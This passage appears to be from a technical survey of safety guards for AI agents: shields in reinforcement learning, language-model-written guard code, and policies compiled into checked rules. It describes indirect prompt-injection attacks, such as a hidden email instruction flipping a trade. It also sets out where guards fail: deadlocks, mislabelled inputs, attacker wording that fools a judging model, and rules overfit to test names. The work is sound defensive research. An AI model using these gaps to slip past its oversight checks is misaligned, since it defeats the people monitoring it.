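A network that trains behind a shield may never learn to act safely without it, and the way training records the shield's interventions makes this likely. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that algorithms which learn only from the current network's choices must store the action the network proposed, even when the shield carried out a different one. The training data then pairs a dangerous proposal with a harmless result, which does little to discourage the network from proposing it again.

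Experiments support the concern. In a two-player snake game in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained without a shield did better than agents trained with one when all shields were turned off, even if the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked action. A possible reason is that the penalty fell on actions that might have led to a collision, while the unshielded agents learned from actual collisions. A shield can also have side effects while it is on. *ShieldNN* (2020) reports that simulated cars trained with an obstacle-avoidance filter hit the kerb more often, in both training and testing, than cars trained without it.

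A network's dependence on its shield need not reduce performance if the shield stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained behind a filter, with no information about the filter, eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, provided the same filter remains in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to work with the filter and avoid needless overrides. In both cases, a filter that blocks safe actions still limits what the network and filter can achieve together.

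The proofs in REVEL already require the shield to check every action, so they still hold if the network depends on it. Dependence is more dangerous when the shield uses a learned model, because when the model is wrong, the network may not have learned to act safely by itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading out the shield during training by applying it with decreasing probability. The network then experiences some of the consequences of its mistakes, so the method is suitable only where those mistakes are tolerable.

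## Language models that write guard code from feedback

A language-model agent acts through text, such as a chess move, a shell command or a call to a payment tool, and its guard usually has no equations of motion to predict what an action will do. A search also can't improve code through small numerical adjustments, as it can with a numerical weight. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write the guard, then run it and give the model the code's failures as text so that it can write a better version.

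The guard is usually part of a *harness*, the ordinary code that connects a language model to its tools and carries out the actions the model chooses.

### Code that checks moves in a game

Games are a simple place to start because their rules settle which actions are legal. In a Kaggle chess competition, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, were due to illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write code to prevent such moves in 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and blackjack. They removed any lists of valid moves from the games' text so that the code couldn't copy them.

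The language model writes two Python functions. `is_legal_action()` reads the board and a proposed move and returns true or false, and `propose_action()` reads the board and returns a legal move. Lou and colleagues run each version in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, and stop a run when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. A component called the Critic collects the errors from at most five failed steps, and the model uses these errors and the old code to write a new version.

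If `is_legal_action()` accepted a move that the game rejected, the language model rewrites both that function and `propose_action()`. If `is_legal_action()` correctly refused the move, the model rewrites only `propose_action()`. Lou and colleagues describe no step for the opposite error, in which `is_legal_action()` refuses a legal move. The search scores a program by the share of its moves that are legal, so a checker that is too strict could apparently still get a perfect score. For example, a chess checker that wrongly forbade castling but was otherwise correct would never let an illegal move through.

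The finished code can take three forms:

- As a *filter*, the code generates a set of legal moves and the language model ranks them.
- As a *verifier*, the code checks the move that the language model has chosen. If the move is illegal, the model gets a warning and tries again. This is a guard in the usual sense, and Lou and colleagues use it for most of their experiments.
- As a *policy*, the code chooses every move itself, and the language model takes no part in the game.

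A policy has to play both legally and well, so it scores 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the reward at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. The policy for Minesweeper works out which squares must be safe and, if there are none, picks the square with the lowest estimated risk. Part of that estimate assumes the board has ten mines, which a comment in the code calls a common set-up.

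The verifier took an average of 14.5 rounds of rewriting for the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used for full matches. Nineteen of the games took fewer than ten rounds, while chess took 64. Policies for 16 single-player games took an average of 89.4 rounds. Chance probably has a large effect on these numbers, since the standard version of the board game Breakthrough took two rounds but a version labelled "small" took 136.

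### Choosing which version to rewrite

The search keeps old versions of the code and must choose which one to rewrite next. If it always picks the best version so far, it may keep rewriting code that never leads to a solution. Lou and colleagues use a method from Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, which treats the choice like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Each program is a machine, and a win is a rewrite that passes every test.

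The method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution for each program's chance of paying out. It draws one random number from each distribution and rewrites the program with the highest number. A promising program usually wins the draw, but any program can win occasionally. The distribution is

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of times that rewriting it has failed to produce a perfect program, and C is the weight given to h. The mean of this distribution is

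(1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

(The paper prints 2C in the denominator, which does not match the distribution.)

Lou and colleagues set the weight to 1, which makes the search switch quickly between programs. Suppose 90% of program A's moves are legal and 50% of program B's, and the search has not yet rewritten either. Their means are 0.63 and 0.50, so the search is more likely to rewrite A first. After one failed rewrite, A's mean drops to 0.475, below B's. With a weight of 10, A's mean would start at 0.83 and fall below B's only after nine failed rewrites.

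The same search can also work with proofs. Tang and colleagues used it to find loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop, and checked each proposal with an SMT solver. The search solved 28 of 38 problems, while a solver designed for these problems solved 23.

AutoHarness checks code with the game instead of an SMT solver. The game can only reject moves that a player tries, so this doesn't prove that the code is correct. Training stops when every move in a round of play is legal, but the code might still fail in other positions. Lou and colleagues then ran ten new tests of 1,000 steps for each game and found no illegal moves. This is good evidence that the code works in similar positions, but when the language model played full matches with its verifier, some illegal moves still occurred in 7 of 16 single-player games.

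### Searching for a written policy and code together

Most tools do not reject harmful actions. A payment tool works the same whether the money goes to a landlord or a thief, so feedback about safety has to come from another source. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets it from benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks with automatic judges. Some tasks are ordinary requests and others are attacks. An attack is direct if the user asks for something harmful, and indirect if the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email.

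Li and colleagues' system searches for a harness with two parts, a written policy and a program. The policy gives instructions to the agent and to any other language models that check its actions. The program can change the agent's instructions, inspect or block each tool call, and inspect the result. The search can rewrite both parts freely, because instructions alone work only if the agent follows them, and a fixed program can enforce only the kinds of rule its author anticipated.

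The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model called the Designer reads a description of the tools and security requirements, along with the results of earlier attempts, and writes a new policy and program.
2. A reviewer, the Criticizer, sends back any rule that seems too closely tied to the test tasks.
3. The agent attempts a growing number of tasks with the new harness.
4. An Analyzer groups the failures by cause and records lessons for the next attempt.

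The score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeed. A harness that refuses everything scores zero, so the score does not reward blanket refusal. But a harness scores one point higher if its task completion rate rises by six percentage points and its attack success rate rises by five. The search can therefore trade safety for performance, as in the tuning of Aegis's threshold.

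Running an agent through many tasks uses many tokens, so the search tests harnesses in stages. On one benchmark, it tests a harness on three tasks, then on a total of 12, and finally on 30. After 12 tasks, it drops the harness only if its score is, with 95% confidence, more than ten points below the score with no guard. In a replay of 22 sets of candidates, this procedure cut evaluation tokens by 43.6% and selected the same winners.

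Several of the resulting rules check what an action does rather than look for suspicious text. In one finance task, a hidden instruction changed an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The guard compared the trade with the user's request and blocked it.

Another guard watches for the sale of an asset combined with a payment to an outside account. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they can drain the customer's account. An early version recognised the pair only if the sale came first. The reviewer wrote a case in which the payment came first, and the next version caught both orders. The new rule might also stop a customer from selling shares to pay a legitimate bill. Li and colleagues note that their tasks include no such case, so the score could not reflect this mistake.

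A third guard limited how many changes an agent could make to telecom accounts. At first, the guard counted changes only after they happened, so an agent could exceed the limit by sending many calls at once. The search fixed this by making the guard count each call before it ran. In a later test, the guard let eight changes through and blocked twelve.

Some checks use a separate copy of the agent's language model, rather than ordinary code, to judge an action, and the program then enforces the answer. By the paper's inventory, 11 of the 15 harnesses for this benchmark contain at least one such check. Reading the program shows when the judging model runs and what information it gets, but not what its output will be.

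### Keeping the search from memorising its tests

A search that uses the same tasks repeatedly can find rules that work only on those tasks. When Li and colleagues ran the telecom search without the reviewer, it produced a personal-data protection rule that applied only to tools named `query_customer` and `query_account`. The rule raised the score, but a tool with a different name could reveal the same data.

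The reviewer receives the harness and the domain description, but not the tasks or earlier scores. It checks each rule for easy workarounds, such as renaming or moving a file, rewording an instruction or using an equivalent tool. If it finds one, the Designer must revise the rule before testing begins.

The review needs to happen before testing. In a file-system search without the reviewer, the Designer identified a guard that recognised dangerous files by name, and wrote two versions that checked the action's effect instead. These versions used more checks, and the search broke ties in favour of the harness with fewer checks, so it kept the name-based version.

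Across three domains, searches without the reviewer scored at least as well on the tasks used in the search, but an average of 19.5 points worse on held-out tasks. Each comparison rests on a single pair of searches, so the evidence is limited. In finance, the gap was 18.6 points even though neither harness had rules tied to particular names, so something other than such rules must also have contributed.

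### Rules simple enough to compare

The free-form programs in EvoSafeHarness are hard to check against one another. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler rules so that a program can find contradictions between them. It represents each action as a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part is filled in from fixed lists of values, so the sensitivity of data, for instance, might be "public", "confidential" or "unknown". VEPA takes some values directly from the agent's logs and uses a language model to fill in those that require reading text.

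A rule is a list of conditions and a decision to allow or refuse. Each condition requires an entry to be inside or outside a certain set, and the rule applies only if all its conditions hold. If no rule applies, the policy abstains and something else, such as a language-model judge, must decide.

Two rules *conflict* if they give opposite decisions and some possible record satisfies both. For rules with opposite decisions, listing the values that both accept for each entry shows whether they conflict. If any entry has no shared value, the rules can never apply together. Otherwise, picking one shared value for each entry gives a *witness*, a record on which the rules disagree.

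Suppose the first rule blocks sending confidential data to an external recipient. After complaints about blocked emails, a language model proposes a second rule that allows any email with prior approval.

| Entry | Rule 1: refuse | Rule 2: allow | Values both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | Confidential | Any | Confidential |
| Recipient | External | Any | External |
| Action | Any | Send email | Send email |
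| Authorization | Any | Approved | Approved |

The rules share a value in every row, so they conflict. The witness is an approved email that sends confidential data to an external recipient. VEPA rejects the patch even if nobody has ever sent such an email, and includes the conflict in its feedback to the language model.

The model could fix the conflict by requiring the data in rule 2 to be public, so that the two rules share no value in the first row. Requiring the data to be "not confidential" would also remove the conflict, but rule 2 would then allow approved emails to external recipients even when the sensitivity of the data was unclear, because VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. The instructions to the language model therefore include a warning to exclude "unknown" explicitly in such conditions.

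This check covers every record that the fixed lists can express, so it is a proof, but it proves only that the rules are consistent. Consistent rules can still be unsafe, since a policy that allows every action has no conflicts. The check also doesn't test whether the language model filled in the record correctly. If the model labels a confidential file "public", the rules will make the wrong decision.

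### Fixing failures without undoing past successes

VEPA starts with no rules and updates its policy as feedback arrives. It sorts the labelled cases into those the current policy decided correctly and those it got wrong or did not cover. A language model then proposes up to 30 patches, each of which may add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.

Each patched policy that passes the conflict check gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for the old failures and one for the old successes. Both scores give equal weight to actions that the guard should allow and actions that it should refuse. VEPA discards a policy if another one scores at least as well on both and clearly better on at least one. From the rest, it selects the policy whose lower score is highest. If one policy scores 0.9 on failures and 0.6 on successes, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8, VEPA selects the second. The old policy would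 score 0 on failures and 1 on successes, so VEPA would select almost any patch over it that fixes some of the failures and keeps most of the successes.

A *regression* is a case that the old policy decided correctly and the new one gets wrong. VEPA never accepts a conflict, but it accepts regressions if the repairs are valuable enough. A patch could therefore allow a dangerous action that the guard used to block. In tests that removed one component at a time, removing the verifier reduced accuracy the most, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

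New rules also have to earn the right to make decisions. VEPA counts the labelled cases to which a rule applies, with s for those that support its decision and c for those that contradict it. It then estimates the rule's error rate with the distribution

Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

and activates the rule when the median is at most 5%. With no contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)), which is 5.2% after 12 supporting cases and 4.8% after 13. A rule therefore needs 13 supporting cases if nothing contradicts it, about 32 if one case does, and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can deactivate it.

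This standard is lenient, because a median of 5% means the true error rate is as likely to be above 5% as below it. To be 95% sure the rate is below 5%, VEPA would need 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. The evidence for a rule may also look stronger than it is, because it includes the cases that prompted the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only feedback that arrives after the rule is written, although rules would then take longer to activate.

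*LiSA* (2026) describes a similar system that also waits for evidence but stores its policy in ordinary language. A language model has to interpret the policy for each decision, so a program cannot check it for conflicts in the same way.

### Where the right answers come from

Each of these methods needs an *oracle*, a source of correct answers. These three systems learn from the results of actions, but some organisations already have a written policy they can derive a guard from.

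AutoHarness has the best oracle because the game checks moves exactly against its rules and responds at once, and an illegal move in training harms nobody. But a legal move is not necessarily a safe action, and few real tools come with such complete rules.

EvoSafeHarness relies on a benchmark's judges, some of which are language models and can make mistakes. The full evaluation has only 30 tasks, so a different verdict on one task changes the score by at least three points. The search can also reuse the same tasks any number of times. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeCoEvo* that a deployed agent cannot do this, because each task arrives once and feedback comes only afterwards. Their system updates a set of written safety rules after every task and retrains a neural guard less often.

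VEPA is designed for such a stream of tasks. Its oracle is a label for whether the guard should have allowed an action. In the experiments, the labels came from benchmarks, and VEPA normally saw them for half of the actions. In real use, people would probably have to supply many of the labels, and a label may come too late to prevent the first harm of a new kind. Because VEPA waits for 13 supporting cases before activating a rule, a rule against a rare but severe harm might never become active.

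*SHE* (2026) and *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describe other systems that revise their safeguards based on past failures. Checking each revision separately may not be enough as revisions accumulate. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports that individually acceptable updates can produce unsafe behaviour together. VEPA's conflict check catches one form of this problem, where two rules disagree about the same action. It would miss two rules that each allow one half of a harmful sequence, such as the sale and the payment that together drain an account.

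## Turning written policies into checked guard code

Many organisations already have a written policy for the work they want an agent to do, so the rules don't have to be learned from failures. A language model now often translates the policy into code, and the guard then enforces whatever the model wrote, including its mistakes. Researchers have tried to find those mistakes before deployment, with methods ranging from running the guard on examples to proving theorems about its code.

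### One clause, from prose to a rule

τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes the policy of an online shop. One clause tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate the policy into rules, and for this clause it proposed a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated.

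The agent authenticates users by looking up their accounts, either by email address or by name and zip code. Both lookups are tools, so the rule blocks them until the user is authenticated. But the user can't be authenticated until a lookup runs, so every conversation fails at the first step. A human clerk would understand that the rule doesn't apply to authentication itself, but a guard applies it as written.

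The corrected rule has these parts:

- **Type:** precondition, meaning that the rule blocks a call until its condition holds
- **Condition:** the user is authenticated
- **Tools:** every tool except the two lookups
- **Clause:** the original sentence from the policy

When the agent proposes a tool call, the guard finds the rules that cover that tool and checks their conditions against a store of facts. These facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, so the store doesn't change if the agent writes that it has already verified the user. When a rule blocks a call, the agent receives the rule and its clause as an error message and can try something else.

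A rule can also be a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds. Preconditions and prohibitions behave differently when a fact is missing. If there is no record of the user's answer, "cancel only if the user has confirmed" blocks the cancellation, while "don't cancel if the user has objected" allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

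### Tests that a language model writes

Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) check guard code with tests, as programmers check most software. As Yu and colleagues describe the system, a language model turns a policy document into guard code for each tool and writes examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it. The system turns these examples into tests and regenerates the code until it passes all of them. Zwerdling and colleagues then scored the resulting code on 61 separate tests written by people.

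The tests can miss the authentication deadlock. Two natural tests would check that the guard stops an agent from cancelling an order before authenticating the user and allows the cancellation afterwards. The faulty rule passes both. Only a test that calls a lookup tool before authentication would expose it, and a model that left this case out of the code may also leave it out of the tests.

### Checking each rule against the tools

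NOMOS looks for such defects directly, without tests. It compiles a policy in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It may only write "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code then works out whether the rule is a precondition or a prohibition. The model does this five times, and NOMOS later keeps only what a majority of the runs agree on.
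3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each proposed rule and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. **Materialise.** Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with its source clause, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The second pass restricts rules to a fixed form because, in an earlier version where the model wrote them freely, some rules blocked exactly what the policy permitted. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed form eliminated this error.

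The third pass needs each tool's schema, which lists the tool's name and arguments, and two tables that people write along with the vocabulary. The first table lists the tools that can make each condition true, and the second lists the arguments that each condition reads. For authentication, the first table contains the two lookup tools, so the pass removes them from the tools that the rule blocks. For "basic economy flights cannot be modified", the pass confirms that the tool for changing flights takes a reservation number, because the guard needs one to find the cabin class.

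Yu and colleagues counted the defects in the rules that a model with 26 billion parameters proposed for two of the benchmark's policies.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that its own condition depends on | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
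| No available tool can ever make the condition true | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total with a structural defect | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

NOMOS repaired the deadlocks and the misplaced confirmation requirements, and rejected most of the other defective rules. Voting and removing duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. None of the proposed rules referred to a nonexistent tool.

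The percentages count proposals from five readings of the same document, so a single misunderstanding can appear up to five times. The four deadlocks in retail may all come from the authentication clause. But the defects matter, because when Yu and colleagues turned the checks off, most of the rules in the finished set could not work properly in either domain.

A stronger translator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Of 91 rules that a frontier model proposed, six read an argument that their tool didn't have. The same model wrote a rule requiring authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. That rule would have made the guard refuse every call, but NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a set of rules, and it dropped the rule then.

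These checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still cause a deadlock if one blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting an error. The checks also can't detect a missing rule. The finished retail rules left out two of the policy's clauses, one about where a refund may go and another about exchanging an item for an identical item.

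### Replaying old conversations

A rule can fit the tools and still be wrong. A telecom company's policy, also from τ²-bench, tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

To catch such rules, NOMOS replays recorded conversations in which an agent without a guard completed its task, and counts how many calls each rule would have blocked. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded a tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues conclude that repairs should target the combination of a rule and a tool, because deleting the whole rule would also have removed the useful check on the phone-line tool.

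NOMOS flags a combination when it refuses at least 90% of the calls. Yu and colleagues chose that threshold with the payment rule in mind, which is the only faulty rule the replay has found. In the airline and retail domains, the highest refusal rate was 83.3%, for a tool with only six recorded calls, so nothing was flagged. The replay only roughly predicts what would happen in use, because a real agent would change its plan after a refusal, while the recording continues unchanged. Since the replay only checks for refusals in successful conversations, it can find rules that are too strict but not rules that are too lax.

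### Searching for contradictions and gaps

If the rules are in a language with a precise mathematical meaning, a program can analyse every case they cover instead of a sample. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, a language for authorisation rules from Amazon Web Services. A language model reads the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the policy, and writes rules that permit or forbid actions. Cedar's tools then check the grammar and confirm that the rules refer only to tools and data that exist. They also look for rules that contradict each other and for *vacuous* rules, which can never affect a decision, such as a rule for queries that ask for both more than 50 records and fewer than 10.

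If the rules fail, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to three times. A second language model compares the rules with the original text, because a logically sound rule can still be unrelated to the clause it came from.

The logical checks would not find the authentication deadlock. Cedar evaluates each call separately, and a rule that blocks everything until the user is authenticated does allow calls afterwards, so it's neither contradictory nor vacuous. The rule also blocks the only tools that could authenticate the user, but the rule alone doesn't show this. One of Mondl and colleagues' finished rules has the same structure but avoids the problem. When a search returns more than one patient, the guard blocks every tool except the two that look up patients, so the agent can still narrow the search.

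Cedar also has no memory of earlier calls. Many clauses depend on what has already happened, such as one that requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. In Mondl and colleagues' system, ordinary code outside Cedar follows the conversation and sets a flag once both steps are done, and the Cedar rule only reads the flag. Most of the difficulty is in the code that sets the flag, which Cedar's analysis does not cover.

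Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, check a whole set of rules against separate statements of what must never happen. Their system reduces each proposed action to a record with a fixed list of entries, much as VEPA does. The entries include whether the action sends something out, where its arguments came from and whether the destination is trusted. A language model proposes rules after reading descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

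Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

In words, r is a possible record, the rules give decision v for it, and that decision breaks the safety assertion. Suppose the assertion is that the agent never sends data to an address it found in untrusted text, and a draft rule refuses such calls unless the address is on a trusted list. Z3 would return a record in which the address came from untrusted text, is on the list, and gets the decision "allow". The language model then has to revise the rules. If Z3 finds no such record, the rules satisfy the assertion in every case the records can express. Administrators confirm the final rules before the guard uses them.

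This check can catch rules that are consistent but unsafe, which a search for contradictions cannot. But it covers only the assertions someone has written. A guard that refuses everything satisfies any assertion about what it must not allow, and so does a guard with the authentication deadlock. ActGov relies on its examples of ordinary tasks to reveal rules that are too strict.

### Proving that the code keeps a contract

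Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, let the language model write the guard as an ordinary Python function, which can express more than a list of rules. They then prove that the function meets a *contract*. A contract has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which the function must make true by the time it finishes. The usual notation is

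{precondition} program {postcondition}

For example, a shop's policy might be that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid, and that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. A first attempt at the guard could be

```python
def allow(refund, paid, approved):
    return refund <= 100 or approved
```

with this contract:

- **Precondition:** refund ≥ 0
- **Postcondition:** if the function returns true, then 0 ≤ paid − refund ≤ paid, and either refund ≤ 100 or a manager has approved

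The middle part of the postcondition says that the shop ends up with at least nothing and at most the original payment. A verifier would reject this code. If the customer paid $50 and asks for $80, the function returns true and the shop is left with −$30. The language model would see the failure and could change the last line to

```python
    return refund <= paid and (refund <= 100 or approved)
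```

The proof now succeeds because the new test ensures that paid − refund is at least zero, and the precondition ensures that it's no more than paid. Without the precondition, the proof would fail, because a "refund" of −$20 would be a charge. The proof therefore covers only calls in which the refund isn't negative, and something else has to rule out negative refunds.

A function that always returned false would also satisfy this contract. Miculicich and colleagues instruct the model to write conditions for what the guard must allow as well as what it must refuse. In the example, the first kind of condition would require the function to return true whenever the refund meets both parts of the policy.

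VeriGuard does the proof last because it takes the most computation. It first looks for ambiguities in the policy and asks the user to resolve them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and repairs the code until it passes. Finally, it gives the code and the contract to Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, and sends any failure back to the language model. In one experiment that added these steps one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof was added, so that benchmark couldn't measure what the proof contributed.

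A language model also writes the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that it reflects what the user meant. If the model had missed the sentence about the customer's payment, it could have left that condition out of both the code and the contract, and the proof of the first version would have succeeded. The authentication clause would have a similar problem. Its natural postcondition is that the guard refuses every call while the user is unauthenticated, and the guard with the deadlock satisfies it. NOMOS finds the deadlock by looking up a tool in a table, because the table contains a fact about the tools that the contract lacks.

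After a violation, VeriGuard can end the task, block the action, stop a single tool call or ask the agent to make a new plan. Asking for a new plan disturbs the agent's work least, but used alone it doesn't prevent the agent from going ahead anyway, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded in tests of this option.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that does some of the proving at run time. Its policy is written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. When the policy forbids a call, the guard searches for a similar call that preserves the user's intent, and returns it with a proof that the policy allows it. The search doesn't use the language model, so the suggestion is as reliable as the policy.

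### Which requirements a rule can express

All these methods need a policy precise enough to translate. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, found that such policies are rare in research. Of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, 61% gave the agent no safety policy, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Only seven stated requirements that a program could plausibly check.

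Hong and colleagues went through three policies sentence by sentence and assessed whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement. They left out sentences that only gave information, and requirements that an agent's behaviour couldn't fulfil.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
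| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Across all three, code could enforce 74% of the requirements. Often it is enough to check the arguments of a call, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. Other simple methods include a fixed dialogue for the user's confirmation and a fixed template for a message. Together, the simple methods covered 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five required tracking where information goes or the order of events. Authentication depends on the order of events, and Hong and colleagues' version of the rule blocks "all other tools" until authentication succeeds, which avoids the deadlock.

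The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should sound neutral.
- **Truthfulness.** The agent should not give information that neither the user nor a tool has provided.
- **Procedure.** The agent should ask for the customer's details first and the details of the trip second.
- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgement about what counts as asking.

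Some of these policies become enforceable if the organisation accepts a different rule, but the guarantee then covers only the new rule. Hong and colleagues suggest that a guard could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay" would get nothing.

The medical policy deserves some caution because language models wrote it, not a hospital. Hong and colleagues had them produce it because MedAgentBench had no safety policy. One model wrote 50 requirements from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis suggested another 5,138, which were reduced to 38 by sampling, merging and splitting. Of the resulting 88 clauses, 57 were requirements that applied to the agent, and 34 of these were enforceable. Hong and colleagues wrote code by hand for 23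 of the 34 but lacked the medical knowledge needed for another ten, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The benchmark already enforced the remaining one.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar pipeline on the same 88 clauses, and they present the 23 as evidence that hand-written rules don't scale. The comparison is a little unfair, since 31 of the 88 aren't requirements a guard could enforce. Their pipeline probably does cover more of the policy, but that doesn't show that its rules are correct. On tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked at least 94% of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. Some of those runs did break the policy, because the agents often failed to obtain confirmation, but a hospital would want to know how many were legitimate.

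### Commercial and open-source tools

Cloud companies now sell or give away tools of this kind. AWS announced one in December 2025 in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*. It sits between an agent and the agent's tools and enforces rules written in Cedar. AWS says that once a customer attaches a policy, it blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

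Mondl and colleagues' guard instead allows every call that no rule forbids. If the translator overlooks a prohibition, this guard lets a harmful action through, and perhaps nobody notices. Under AWS's default, the translator's mistake would be to miss a permission, which stops legitimate work, so somebody will probably complain.

AWS also has a product that uses logic to check an agent's written answers instead of its tool calls. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy, and introduces tools for improving the policy.

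In August 2026, Google released a verifier for its Common Expression Language (CEL), which many systems use for short conditions. The main reason for the verifier, according to Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), is that AI agents write and rewrite policies. The verifier uses Z3 and supports three kinds of query.

It can test whether two versions of a rule always agree. In Google's example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in the production system only. An agent shortens it to

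is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443

CEL evaluates "and" (&&) before "or" (||), so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports a request for port 443 outside production as a case where the two versions differ.

The verifier can also test whether a condition is always true. For example, if an engineer assumes that every port is either at most 80 or above 1024, the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

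Finally, the verifier can check whether a policy satisfies a separate assertion, as ActGov does. In Google's example, a policy should never admit a privileged program to the production system without approval or an administrator's request. But its first rule admits every such program, and CEL policies use the first rule that matches, so the later rule that requires approval never applies. The verifier finds this error from the assertion alone, so no one has to guess which test would reveal it.

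If the answer depends on a function the verifier can't interpret, the verifier reports an inconclusive result. It also examines nested data only to a depth the user sets, so a proof about complicated data may cover less than the "infinite spectrum of inputs" that Google advertises. CEL already has a role in controlling agents. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* explains how to write conditions for its Agent Gateway, such as a condition on a request's destination address.

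NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited access to the outside. A supervisor program checks every request that leaves the sandbox and can allow an agent to read from a service while blocking it from writing to it. The supervisor also keeps passwords and keys outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request passes. A policy prover analyses the permissions before use. It is designed to use Z3 to check whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write to something it should only read (OpenShell, 2026). These checks apply to almost any agent, so a customer can benefit from them without writing assertions, but a business would still need other rules for matters such as refunds or patients.

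### Where a language model remains

A language model may translate the policy into the guard's rules before the agent runs, and it may also interpret events for the guard while the agent is running.

| System | What the language model writes beforehand | What it interprets at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Zwerdling and colleagues | Guard code and examples for tests | Nothing |
| Yu and colleagues | Rules with conditions from a fixed vocabulary | Nothing |
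| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar rules | Nothing; ordinary code tracks the conversation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rules, which administrators confirm | Some entries in the record, such as where an argument came from |
| Miculicich and colleagues | Guard code, tests and contract | The arguments of the guard function |

Hong and colleagues class any guard that depends on a language model as probabilistic, even if the model only writes the rules, which seems too strict. A translation mistake stays in the written rules, so people can look for it before the guard is used, and it won't recur once corrected. The guard will also treat the same facts the same way every time. It remains uncertain whether the rules match the policy, but this is also true when a person writes them.

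Using a model to interpret events is a more serious weakness, because the model can make a new mistake on any call. In VeriGuard, the model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the values that the guard function needs. If it reads an $800 refund as $80, the guard function will approve the refund based on the wrong amount, even though the function has been proved correct. An attacker who supplies some of the text can also try to word it so that the model misreads it.

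Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by letting the model choose only from fixed values. For instance, it can label an account number as coming from the user or from an untrusted email, but it can't decide whether the payment goes ahead. This makes mistakes rarer and easier to study, but the proof still assumes that the labels are right. If the model mislabels one dangerous call in 200 and no other rule stops that call, it gets through, whatever Z3 has proved about the rules.

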